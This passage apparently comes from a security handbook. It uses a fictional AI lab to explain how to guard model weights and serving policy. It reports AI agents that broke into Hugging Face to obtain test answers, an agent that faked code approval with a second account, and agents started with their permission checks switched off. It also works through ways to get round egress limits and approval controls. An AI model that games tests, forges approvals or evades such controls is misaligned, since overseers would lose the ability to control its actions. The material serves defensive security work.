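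5. The policy updater can write to the policy store. Its code copies only approved changes, but its permission has no such limit.
6. The deployer has the `bind` permission, which an engineer gave it for setting up accounts when a new model version comes out. Halyard's stores and key service look up staff roles in the cluster, so the deployer can give any staff role to any account.
7. The platform operator can act as the deployer, in order to repair it.

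The worker's second arrow leads to the deployer, and the deployer leads to everything else, so the worker can reach all six powers. The platform operator can too, despite having only one arrow. The roles that need a colleague's approval don't prevent this, because someone who can assign any role can also appoint the colleague who approves.

Halyard removes the `bind` permission and leaves the access administrator to set up accounts for new versions. It then repeats the calculation and makes two more cuts.

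| Grants removed so far | Inference worker reaches | Platform operator reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six powers | All six powers |
| The deployer's `bind` permission | Read weights, change policy, stop, restart | Change policy, stop, restart |
| Also the worker's right to list secrets | Read weights | Change policy, stop, restart |
| Also the policy updater's place in the workers' namespace | Read weights | Stop, restart |

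After the last cut, both accounts match the table. The first cut removes both accounts' powers over logs and access, but an intruder in the worker can still change the serving policy and stop the service. If Halyard had started by removing the worker's right to list secrets, that cut alone would have reduced the worker's powers from six to one but left the operator with all six. Which grant to remove first depends on which account Halyard expects to be compromised.

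The operator can still start a program under the worker's account, but he can no longer access the weights. The key service does not release a key to that program because the signed evidence shows the wrong software. This works only as long as Halyard removes retired versions from the key policy and rejects privileged pods, which could read the memory of other workers on the same machine.

Simple arrows don't show powers that require two permissions together. A user who can only create certificate requests, or only approve them, gains little, but a user who can do both can log in under another name. Halyard represents such cases as rules with two conditions and checks them alongside the arrows. Nicolas Blank, technology chief of the consultancy NBConsult, similarly writes in IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026) that an identity that can read several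 data sources, call management interfaces and fetch secrets may be able to combine these permissions in ways nobody considered when approving each one.

The graph also leaves out undiscovered software flaws. A cautious analyst would assume there is a flaw at each point that handles outside data, and add an arrow from the worker to the machine it runs on.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing took over a worker at Hugging Face and followed arrows of this kind through much of the company's internal infrastructure. OpenAI has confirmed that its models carried out the intrusion, which it had not intended, and attributes much of the activity to an internal research model. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the answers to their own test, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s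 Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face published an unusual amount about its own mistakes, first in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and then in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, spanning about four and a half days from July 9 to July 13. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the timeline by Delinea, which sells identity security.

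The attackers got in through a worker that processes the datasets users upload. Delinea's analysis lets us list what each identity or credential on their route allowed.

| Identity or credential | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Dataset worker | Reading its own settings, which contained cloud keys and a permanent database password, and obtaining the cloud credentials of its machine |
| The machine | Logging in to the cluster and obtaining tokens for the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods |
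| Storage driver | Creating pods anywhere in the cluster |
| One production secret | Using any of the 136 keys stored in it |
| Private-network key | Adding devices to the company's internal network, with access to its software-building systems |
| Service connector | Full administration of every cluster that accepted its credential |
| Token-signing key | Issuing valid identity tokens |

Several of these grants were far broader than the task required. A dataset worker doesn't need its machine's cloud credentials, which carry more privilege than the worker's own. A storage driver may need to create some pods, but this one could create them across the whole cluster, and Hugging Face had no rule that rejected privileged pods. According to Kubernetes' guidance, the two together amount to control of the machines.

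The agents gained the most reach through the connector, an internal program that stood in front of several clusters. Hugging Face had given it one credential for all of them, and that credential belonged to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members skip every permission check. Once the agents had the credential, they became full administrators of two clusters within a second, then reached most of the others that accepted it. They used it at 22:43 on July 11, about twelve and a half hours after reading the dataset worker's own token at 10:10.

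A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the connector needs there, would have confined each theft to one cluster. It would help much less if Halyard created ten such credentials and kept them all in one place. The agents read a single object and got 136 keys, including the connector's credential and the private-network key. Everywan, a vendor whose blog discusses the same timeline, argues that the reach of a stolen credential depends on the ones stored next to it. In a reach calculation, each such collection is a point with an arrow to every key inside it, so every key someone adds for convenience adds an arrow.

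The agents used the network key to enroll devices 181 times, which supports the case for short-lived identities. Tailscale, which supplies the network software, acknowledged that workload identity federation and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. The signing key could have been used to do even more damage, but the only use of the forged tokens that Hugging Face saw was to read the agents' own private datasets.

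The agents did little harm with this access, but the permissions would have allowed an intruder with a different aim to do much more. The agents read five customer datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions, along with some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. They sent their destructive cloud requests only in a mode that simulates the result.

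Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It blocked all pods from obtaining their machine's cloud credentials, which Delinea considers the most valuable single step for stopping the attack. This is a settings change that requires no purchase, and it blocks the attack early, before any of the steps that relied on the machine's identity. Blocking the attack at the connector would have stopped it later, but would also have limited an intruder who got in some other way.

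Delinea observes that a human attacker could have used the same gaps, and the grants would have been excessive in any year. The agents made the route easier to find. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of their 17,600 actions failed. The account also noted that such agents can test many more paths and quickly replace one that fails. Halyard could once hope that no attacker would have the patience to connect a forgotten script's token to the `bind` permission, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts over a weekend doesn't need a diagram of the cluster to find that connection.

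### Removing what nobody uses

Excessive permissions accumulate because adding a permission fixes a visible fault, whereas removing one might cause a fault. Everywan suggests that a collection of 136 keys starts with three and grows over the years. Kubernetes recommends periodic reviews for redundant entries, partly because an attacker who can create an account with the same name as a deleted user inherits all the rights still bound to that name.

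The main objection to narrow permissions is that they break services, and that the repairs leave the company worse off. Suppose an inference worker fails because a new release needs one more permission. The engineer on call sees a refusal but can't tell which others will follow, so he grants a wildcard permission. The service recovers, and nobody has a reason to review the wildcard. A slightly broader role at the start would have avoided the problem. Complexity makes the problem more likely. *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls*, published by Certitude, a security consultancy that favors least privilege, warns that fine-grained roles make a system harder to understand and advises companies to keep them simple.

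Operators of large services have good reason to fear such failures. Hugging Face's secrets tool could restart containers automatically whenever a secret changed, but the company's engineers preferred to wait for a manual redeployment. They accepted some delay so that they could control when containers restarted, partly because the service was handling more than ten million requests a minute. Engineers this cautious about changing a secret will be just as cautious about deleting a permission.

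Trimming permissions based on usage addresses part of the objection. Halyard records which permissions each account uses over, say, 90 days and compares them with the permissions it has granted. It warns each account's owner about the unused ones, removes them in a test cluster, and then removes them in production. If a removed permission turns out to be needed, the on-call engineer can quickly restore that one, and so has less reason to grant a wildcard.

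Halyard can measure progress better by recalculating the platform operator's reach after each removal than by tracking the share of permissions that go unused, which indicates little about reach. For example, the deployer might have 50 permissions and have used 10 of them in the last 90 days, so 80 percent went unused. The 40 unused ones are `bind` and 39 harmless rights to read settings. If Halyard removes the 39, the unused share falls to 9 percent, but the platform operator can still reach all six powers. Removing only `bind` cuts his reach to three, although the unused share stays at about 80 percent. The share also depends on the length of the record and on whether a wildcard counts as one permission or as the hundreds it covers.

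Trimming can remove permissions that are needed only for rare tasks. Halyard's incident lead may not have stopped the service in 90 days, and a program that replaces keys once a year will look idle for most of it. Halyard has to mark such permissions by hand and rehearse the tasks that need them. The audit log can also omit activity, because commands that go through a machine's proxy interface don't appear in it. A monitoring tool that relies on that interface would seem not to use its permission, and would fail when Halyard removed the permission.

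A record of use also doesn't show whether a task needs a permission or merely uses it. The worker in Halyard's graph might list the secrets in its namespace every time it starts, only to find one setting, and trimming would leave that right in place. To remove it, an engineer has to give the worker another way to get the setting. The shared connector at Hugging Face would have posed the same problem. A credential that serves several clusters is likely to be in regular use, and membership of `system:masters` doesn't come with a list of permissions to trim. According to Kubernetes, deleting role bindings does not reduce such a member's access at all. To narrow the connector's access, someone has to work out what it does in each cluster, write a role for it and move it out of the group.

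## When must a second person approve access to the weights?

Halyard's permission table lets the weight custodian read the weights only "with approval", while the inference workers read them without human approval. The control plane may start dozens of workers a day, and anyone who had to confirm each start would soon approve them without checking, so the key service relies on signed evidence of the worker's software instead. Halyard requires a second person's approval for any action that would give a human readable weights or the means to get them, including edits to the key policy.

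### One request from start to finish

Suppose workers running the newest model give garbled answers, and the custodian wants to compare their copy of the weights with the original. Halyard's procedure follows the two-party control in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.

1. The custodian signs in to the access service, the program that hands out temporary permissions, and touches a physical security key.
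2. He writes down why he needs the weights.
3. The access service sends the request to a second person, who approves or refuses it there and then.
4. If she approves, the service lets him read that one version of the model.
5. After two hours the permission expires, whether or not he has finished.

The physical key, the written reason, the approval at the time of the request and the automatic expiry come from Anthropic's description. Halyard chose the two hours and the single version.

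A hardware key protects against fake login pages. A stolen password works on any computer, but the key is bound to the real site's address (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so a fake page gets nothing it can use. Malicious software on the custodian's laptop can still act in his name once he has signed in, but the thief would then also need the second person's approval to access the weights.

Security engineers call a permission that people always hold "standing access" and one that they request for a task and then lose "just-in-time access." With just-in-time access, if the custodian needs the weights for two hours a month, he holds the permission for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours. A thief who takes over his account at a random moment has less than a 0.3 percent chance of finding the permission active. At any other time the thief has to request it, and a colleague sees the request. Halyard's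 security staff also have less to watch, because any person's reading of the weights outside those 24 hours is suspect. Most of this benefit would disappear if the approver could grant a whole quarter's access in advance.

The second person approves only the start of the work. The custodian is then alone with the weights for two hours, and nothing in the procedure ensures that he does what he wrote on the form. Halyard can often avoid this problem by giving him a tool that does the work without showing him the weights. For example, a program can compare two copies by computing a short fingerprint of each and reporting whether they match. In October 2024, Anthropic likewise planned to give its researchers tools that don't require direct access to model weights.

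### Where the practice comes from

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares two-party control to the most secure vaults, which open only with two keys held by two people. It also mentions similar review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Anthropic wrote that major technology companies already used two-party control widely to guard against both advanced attackers and their own staff, but it didn't name any of these companies.

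In 2023, Anthropic proposed that nobody have persistent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for a limited period and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models, and thought that even small AI companies could manage it. The October 2024 plan aimed more specifically to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. It paired the approval with mandatory code review, since someone who could rewrite the access service unnoticed could bypass the approval. By February 2026, Anthropic required a second employee's approval for access to the weights and "other sensitive resources", and made holders of privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour.

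Much less is public about other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Google, based its brief on members' publications and discussions with their security experts. The Forum recommends requiring joint approval by administrators and avoiding persistent credentials. But the brief doesn't attribute these practices to particular members, so readers can't tell from it whether an engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could copy the weights without a second person's approval.

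### What became of the written commitments

A company can drop a security practice more easily than it can drop a published commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied security requirements to a model's capabilities. For example, before training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, the company needed security that could, at a minimum, stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic calls such rules if-then commitments.

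Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company commits to maintaining or improving its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it introduced in May 2025. It now recommends that the whole industry have security against the best-resourced states, but says it cannot follow that recommendation unconditionally if its competitors don't. It has also stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels because it found such lists too rigid.

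Two-party control remained a practice after the policy was rewritten, but the policy itself refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls". The company's risk reports, due every three to six months, specify those controls. The company must either keep to the practices described in the reports or track and report noteworthy changes. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. That seems a fair judgment of the policy as a whole. But outsiders can no longer say in advance how strongly the weights must be protected against theft for a given capability, and have to wait for the next report.

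### How much a second approval reduces the risk

Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each year of taking over any given staff account at Halyard, independently of the others. Fifty people can each read the weights without a second person's approval. The chance that all 50 accounts stay safe for a year is 0.98^50, or 36.4 percent, so the chance that attackers take over at least one is 63.6 percent.

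If two people must act together, attackers need two accounts. With 50 accounts, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised, attackers have a 63.6 percent chance of getting at least one. The chance that they get exactly one, which would no longer be enough, is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or 37.2 percent. That leaves a 26.4 percent chance that they get two or more.

Halyard then cuts the list from 50 people to five. The chance of losing at least one account falls to about 10 percent, and the chance of losing two to about 0.4 percent. Shortening the list alone reduces the risk more than adding the second approval alone, and it is less of a burden, because most of the 50 probably never needed the weights. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights also recommends reducing the number of people authorized to access them.

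Halyard could also keep all 50 people but allow 45 only to make requests and the other five only to approve them. Attackers would then need at least one account from each group, and their chance would fall from 26 percent to about 6 percent.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic in one respect, because they count a year in which attackers take one account in January and another in November, although Halyard may have recovered the first by then. If each takeover lasts a month, the chance that takeovers of two of the 50 accounts overlap is about 7 percent. An overlap is more likely the longer a thief stays hidden, so the benefit of the second approval depends partly on how fast Halyard notices the first takeover.

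### When two accounts fail together

The larger error in the calculation is in the opposite direction, because it treats accounts at the same company as independent when they are not. One management program updates all of Halyard's laptops, so an attacker who controls it can install software on the requester's and the approver's machines within the same hour. An attacker who controls the shared sign-on system can log in as both people. Their hardware keys won't prevent this if the system also lets the attacker enroll new keys in their names.

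Some good controls make the requester and approver more dependent on the same systems. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved company devices to sign in to systems that contain weights. This keeps out a thief using his own computer, but the requester and approver must then both rely on the same fleet of company devices.

Requiring a second approver also adds little protection if that person accepts every request out of habit, because a thief then needs only one account. The table shows the yearly chance that attackers reach the weights under different assumptions.

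| Arrangement | 50 eligible people | Five eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 64% | 10% |
| Two must act, all accounts independent | 26% | 0.4% |
| Two must act, with a 1% yearly chance that one failure exposes every account | 27% | 1.4% |
| Two must act, but the approver accepts half of all forged requests | 45% | 5% |

The shared failure more than triples the risk for the group of five but hardly changes it for the group of 50, whose risk is already high. Requiring three approvers out of five wouldn't help much, since it would only lower the risk from 1.4 to 1.0 percent. If the accounts were independent, it would cut the risk from 0.4 percent to below 0.01 percent. Halyard would do better to give its approvers a separate device that the laptop management program can't reach, and to enroll hardware keys in person.

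An approval also gives no protection if one attacker controls both accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents that had access to the live internet. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval of the change. Strangers can't register with Halyard's access service as they can with open-source projects, but Halyard's access administrator could create a second account for the same purpose if a colleague didn't have to confirm her assignments.

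### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

If the thief gets both accounts, he can read the weights, but he still has to move them out of Halyard's network, and they are very large. Egress bandwidth limits cap how fast data can leave the secure environment where the weights are. Anthropic had a preliminary version of these limits in place in May 2025. It considers them more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, many of which are common at security-conscious companies.

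Halyard's two-terabyte model would take about 4.4 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at ten megabits per second. The lower limit gives Halyard's staff up to 18 days to notice a steady stream of data and block it, but a thief can still take the whole model if nobody is watching the alarms.

A thief can try to get around the limit in several ways.

If Halyard sets the limit separately for each machine, the thief can split the model across 20 machines and send out all two terabytes in about 22 hours. The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the environment. The thief can also spread the transfer over time to avoid triggering an alarm. At five gigabytes a day, this would take 400 days, by which time the model may be out of date.

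**Compression.** Lossless compression saves relatively little space because much of the data in trained weights looks random. Rounding saves more, and engineers routinely round weights from 16 bits to four so that models fit on smaller machines, though this lowers quality somewhat. A thief who does this has to move only half a terabyte, which takes under five days at ten megabits per second. Halyard should base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

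An attacker could hide stolen weights among the model's answers, which have to leave the environment. If 20,000 customers each receive text at 200 bytes per second, the answers alone amount to 32 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 megabits per second on all traffic would block most of them. Halyard can instead send all answers through the gateway, which tracks how much text each customer requested, and apply the cap to every other route.

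When Halyard opens a new data center, it has to send the whole model there, and it can't wait the 18 days that would take under the cap. It needs a faster route for bulk transfers that skips the cap, and a thief will look for that route first. Halyard can fix the route's destination in advance, keep the route closed between transfers, and require two people to open it.

According to Anthropic, introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing a model unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker deep inside its systems. By February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

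A stricter option is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and that it planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes did not focus on physical security, which matters more once a thief's best option is to carry a disk out of the building.

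### Insiders with legitimate access

A person trusted to guard the weights may be the one who steals them. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of insider by their access to systems that process the weights, not by their skill, so its terms are easy to misread. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. By this definition, a brilliant programmer in the sales department is a basic insider, and anyone who may request access through the two-party control is a sophisticated one.

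The ASL-3 security standard covers basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones. Its scope therefore leaves out the people who use the two-party control as intended, although the control may still deter or expose them. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion that month, just before activating the standard.

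The policy's change log gives the reasons. The standard addresses the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, was a more likely cause than theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal a model did not change the risk much. Theft of the weights was generally irrelevant to the other danger, AI systems that sabotage the company from within.

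The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about the small number of possible thieves is weaker. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but no less harmful, because a single employee who publishes the weights gives everyone a permanent, unguarded copy.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave a different explanation, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers required more security investment than it had made. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the company added that no frontier model developer, itself included, had reached that level of security. It also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow, because stricter customer checks and other safeguards make it harder to misuse models through the normal service.

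Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stricter controls once AI can automate the work of large research teams. Under its recommendation, developers would have to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not gain much help in causing a catastrophe. It wants these controls to restrict the chief executive too. Its own nearest goal is to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027. AI will search these records for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems.

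RAND's 2024 report recommends that developers run insider-threat programs, keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and harden the interfaces through which people use the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies running an insider-threat program should log and monitor what users do, keep permission records up to date, label sensitive data and train employees to hold each other to account.

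Requiring a second approval can deter an insider because it puts his name, his stated reason and the time on record, and many people won't steal under those conditions. It is less reliable at catching him, since a custodian knows which reasons sound normal and even a careful colleague may well approve his dishonest request. A determined insider could also recruit an accomplice to approve it. If the access service picks the approver at random from four colleagues, instead of letting him choose, the accomplice gets the request only a quarter of the time. The egress limit is especially useful against insiders because it applies whoever approved the access.

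### Delay, habit and exceptions

The short list of approvers that made theft unlikely also slows approvals. Suppose each colleague has a one-in-four chance of being reachable at three in the morning. If five people are eligible, including the custodian, he can ask the other four, and there is a 32 percent chance that none of them answers. With 50 eligible people, he would almost always find someone. Halyard can keep the list at five by paying its approvers to take turns on call.

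Approval fatigue is harder to fix with money. If Halyard handles 20 requests a week and receives a forged one every few years, an approver who approves every request without reading it will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. She will come to see reading the requests as a waste of effort.

There is little public evidence on how carefully approvers at AI companies read these requests. In 2023, Anthropic argued for the control by pointing to its use elsewhere, but gave no measurements of how well it worked. In its 2025 description, Anthropic claimed that the control makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights, but didn't say how many requests approvers refuse. The expiry, the record and the need for a second account all work even when the approver is careless. Any further reduction in risk depends on her attention, and Halyard shouldn't count on it without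 testing.

Halyard can measure how often approvers accept forged requests by sending some of its own. The result replaces the guess of one half in the table. But even if approvers refuse all 20 forged requests in a small test, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Halyard should also stop a thief from trying one approver after another. If each of four colleagues would accept a forged request one time in ten, a thief who can ask all four succeeds 34 percent of the time. A refusal should therefore block the request with every approver and alert the person whose name was used.

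Delay and fatigue create pressure for exceptions. An engineer might get standing access during a difficult launch, or an old script might keep a permission because nobody wants to rewrite it. In the example with five eligible people, adding one account with standing access raises the yearly risk from 0.4 percent to 2.4 percent, so most of the risk comes from that account.

Real companies also have to deal with exceptions to their security controls. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as work still to do. Its August 2026 report redacts caveats on six of its ten main controls for the weights without identifying the six, as ai.rud.is points out, so outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval is among them. The report also describes an agent on a sensitive cluster that started other agents with their permission checks switched off, because of old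 instructions that were still in place. The company found out because one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Halyard gives each exception an owner and an expiry date, and includes it in every calculation of who can reach the weights.

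## Who may change the rules the service enforces?

An attacker can get attack code from Halyard's model without stealing the weights, by changing one setting in the policy store and then asking for the code through the ordinary website. The workers' signed evidence doesn't cover the serving policy. Every machine still runs the right software, so the evidence still matches and the key service keeps releasing keys.

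### What counts as serving policy

| Setting | Ordinary change | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tell the model about a new product | Slant the answers to every customer, or only those that mention a chosen company |
| Classifier threshold | Refuse fewer harmless chemistry questions | Let through most of what the classifier should stop |
| Exemption list | Admit a vetted security firm | Add his own account |
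| Routing | Move customers to a new model version | Send his questions to a test worker with no classifier |
| Access rules | Give a new colleague a role | Make himself policy owner |

Halyard counts access rules as serving policy because anyone who can rewrite them can take control of the other four rows.

Changing the policy is more useful to an attacker than stealing the weights, except that theft is permanent and Halyard can reverse a setting within minutes of noticing the change. Someone with a false exemption runs the model on Halyard's accelerators, while a thief has to supply his own. The exemption also carries over when Halyard releases a better model, whereas a stolen copy becomes outdated. Changing one line in the system prompt can also alter what all of Halyard's customers read, which is impossible with a stolen copy alone.

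### One change, from proposal to rollback

Chemistry teachers complain that Halyard's classifier blocks harmless questions. It blocks any text that scores above 0.80, and the policy owner wants to raise the limit to 0.85.

1. She enters the new value and her reason in the policy repository, which keeps every earlier version, and signs the proposal with her hardware key.
2. A test program runs the classifier at both limits on a fixed set of questions and attaches the results.
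3. A colleague reads the proposal and the results, and approves that exact version. If the policy owner edits it afterwards, the approval lapses.
4. The review system checks the approval, gives the policy a version number and signs it.
5. The policy updater, which has no signing key, copies the signed policy to the policy store.
6. The new limit applies to 1 percent of traffic for an hour, then to 10 percent, then to everyone.
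7. If complaints or errors rise, the updater puts the previous signed version back.

The tests come before the review because reviewers can't judge a number like 0.85 by looking at it. Suppose the test set contains 2,000 forbidden questions, of which 60 get through at 0.80 and 75 at 0.85. If an attacker using the policy owner's account proposes 0.98 instead, only two digits change, but reviewers can see from the results that 1,400 forbidden questions would get through.

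Halyard took the rule about late edits from *Source*, part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. SLSA also requires that reviewers can clearly see what the change would do. Each approval applies to only one place, so a prompt that a colleague approved for an experiment needs a new review before it reaches customers.

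Gradual rollout catches faults that affect many requests, like the one behind the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, but it is slower to reveal rare ones. If Halyard answers a million questions an hour and first applies a new policy to 1 percent of them, a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of spoiling none in the first hour. Gradual rollout is useless against a false exemption for one account, because nothing changes for anybody else, so the reviewer has to catch it.

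An attacker could also use rollback to restore an exemption that Halyard has withdrawn, because old policies still have valid signatures. The updater may therefore go back only one version without a new review, and the gateway keeps a separate list of withdrawn exemptions that no rollback can alter.

### How the machines refuse an unreviewed change

None of this helps if the machines also accept settings that skipped the procedure. Google (2019) addresses this problem with Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks both the code and the configuration that Google deploys. Borg is the system that starts and manages programs across Google's clusters.

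Suppose an engineer on the Google team that runs a service tries to start a program with an extra command-line option that switches off a safeguard. As a member of that team, he has the right to start programs under the service's identity. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes what happens by default.

1. Borg's central controller asks the authorization check whether the program meets the policy for that service.
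2. The check looks for provenance, a signed record from the build system of the source code and settings that went into the program. Google requires at least one engineer other than the author to approve most source code.
3. It also checks the settings supplied at launch, which have to go through the same review as code. The engineer's extra option did not.
4. The controller refuses to start the program and gives it no certificate, so it can't prove an identity to any other service.

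The refusal doesn't depend on the engineer's motives, and it also applies to a thief using his account.

Google allows some exceptions. Services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies, and a few services have opted out of the blocking check with a justification. For these, Google relies on another check that examines running programs at least once a day and notifies the owner of any that break the rules. Engineers can also override the block in an emergency, which alerts the central security team. Another exception is especially relevant to AI companies. Google found that human review before each deployment doesn't suit machine learning code that engineers revise repeatedly, and it uses other controls there.

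SLSA grew partly out of Google's system and lets other organizations apply the same ideas. A program called a verifier compares the provenance of each piece of software with recorded expectations. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, the verifier rejects software if its provenance has no valid signature, or if it was built from an unofficial copy of the code, from an experimental branch or with unexpected settings.

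The first full version of SLSA could show that a program matched its source code, but not that anyone had reviewed that code. A malicious insider could put a back door into the official repository and still get a flawless provenance record. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, filled this gap by grading how an organization controls its source code (SLSA, 2025). Level 3 requires the repository to enforce the organization's rules continuously, and Level 4 also requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. SLSA's documentation cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange where a contractor redirected funds to himself with a change that a second person could have caught.

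Anthropic was using SLSA to verify signatures in its build pipeline by May 2025. For code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, it also required signed changes, extra reviews for some changes, and a designated team to own each critical part. Anthropic didn't mention system prompts or exemption lists when it described these rules.

Google's check takes place mainly when a program starts, but Halyard's thresholds and exemptions change while the workers are running. Halyard's gateway, classifier and workers therefore verify every new policy before using it. They check the review system's signature, the approval by someone other than the author, the policy's source branch and its version number. If any check fails, they keep their current policy and raise an alarm.

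An attacker who takes over the policy updater, or an administrator account on the policy store's database, can write anything to the store, but the machines will ignore it. He can also withhold a genuine policy, such as one that withdraws his exemption. To detect this, the review system re-signs the current policy every ten minutes, and the machines raise an alarm if they receive no new signature for an hour.

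### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI twice acknowledged that an employee had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without authorization. In both cases, the employee already had the access needed to make the change.

The first case came to light in February, when users of the social network X got Grok to print its instructions, which included a line to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. It isn't clear from his remarks whether a reviewer approved the line or never looked at it. xAI removed it after users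 complained. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because anyone could read the prompts, but this meant that users reviewed the change only after it had gone live.

The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). This time, xAI acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). Machines that refuse unsigned prompts would address that kind of failure, but they would not have helped in February if a careless reviewer had approved the line.

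Both changes were easy to notice. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, concluded that whoever made the May change made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, a version that appeared only in conversations about South Africa might have stayed in place much longer.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team on duty around the clock, as Cheddar reported.

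xAI did publish its prompts, but two months later the published record proved incomplete. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to another part of Grok's code brought back instructions that xAI had retired, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such prompts on his weblog, pointed out that the wording xAI blamed had never appeared in its public repository, which staff updated by hand.

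Later accounts disagree about whether xAI still publishes its prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing them across its products. Around April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published its chat systems' prompts. His remark doesn't show that xAI had stopped, and he may not have counted xAI's repository, which he had already found incomplete.

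The promise about review is harder for outsiders to check. The July update shows that guarding the prompt file is not enough, because other code could add instructions to the model's input. Halyard's workers accept standing instructions only if the signed policy contains them, no matter which program supplies them. Sixteen hours is a long time for the monitoring team to leave such a fault running.

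### Exemptions for vetted customers

A security firm that studies malicious software needs answers that Halyard's classifier would normally block. In 2025, Anthropic had a system for exempting such customers from certain classifier actions. It considered organizations it already had a relationship with, and checked that they were legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed its usage policy. It could exempt those that passed, but it continued to monitor them and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on. Its policy at the time also required it to show that the other controls on these customers gave equivalent assurance.

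Customers must have basic security because the exemption belongs to an account, and anyone who steals the firm's credentials also gets the exemption. Halyard therefore ties each exemption to one service identity at the customer and to one category of question, so a firm that studies malware gets no exemption for questions about biological weapons.

At Halyard, the sales owner may forward a customer's application for an exemption but has no part in the decision. The policy owner proposes the exemption, and a safety reviewer who doesn't report to the head of sales approves it. The sales owner earns a commission when the customer signs, but other people deal with the consequences if the customer misuses the model a year later. An impostor would also contact her first, because her job is to help customers. Halyard's sales staff object that they know the customers best and that a stranger will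 refuse good ones. As a compromise, the sales owner supplies the evidence, and the reviewer has three working days to decide.

The record for each exemption lists the customer's identity, the category, the purpose, the evidence, both staff members and an end date. The gateway enforces the end date automatically, because a calendar reminder is easy to ignore.

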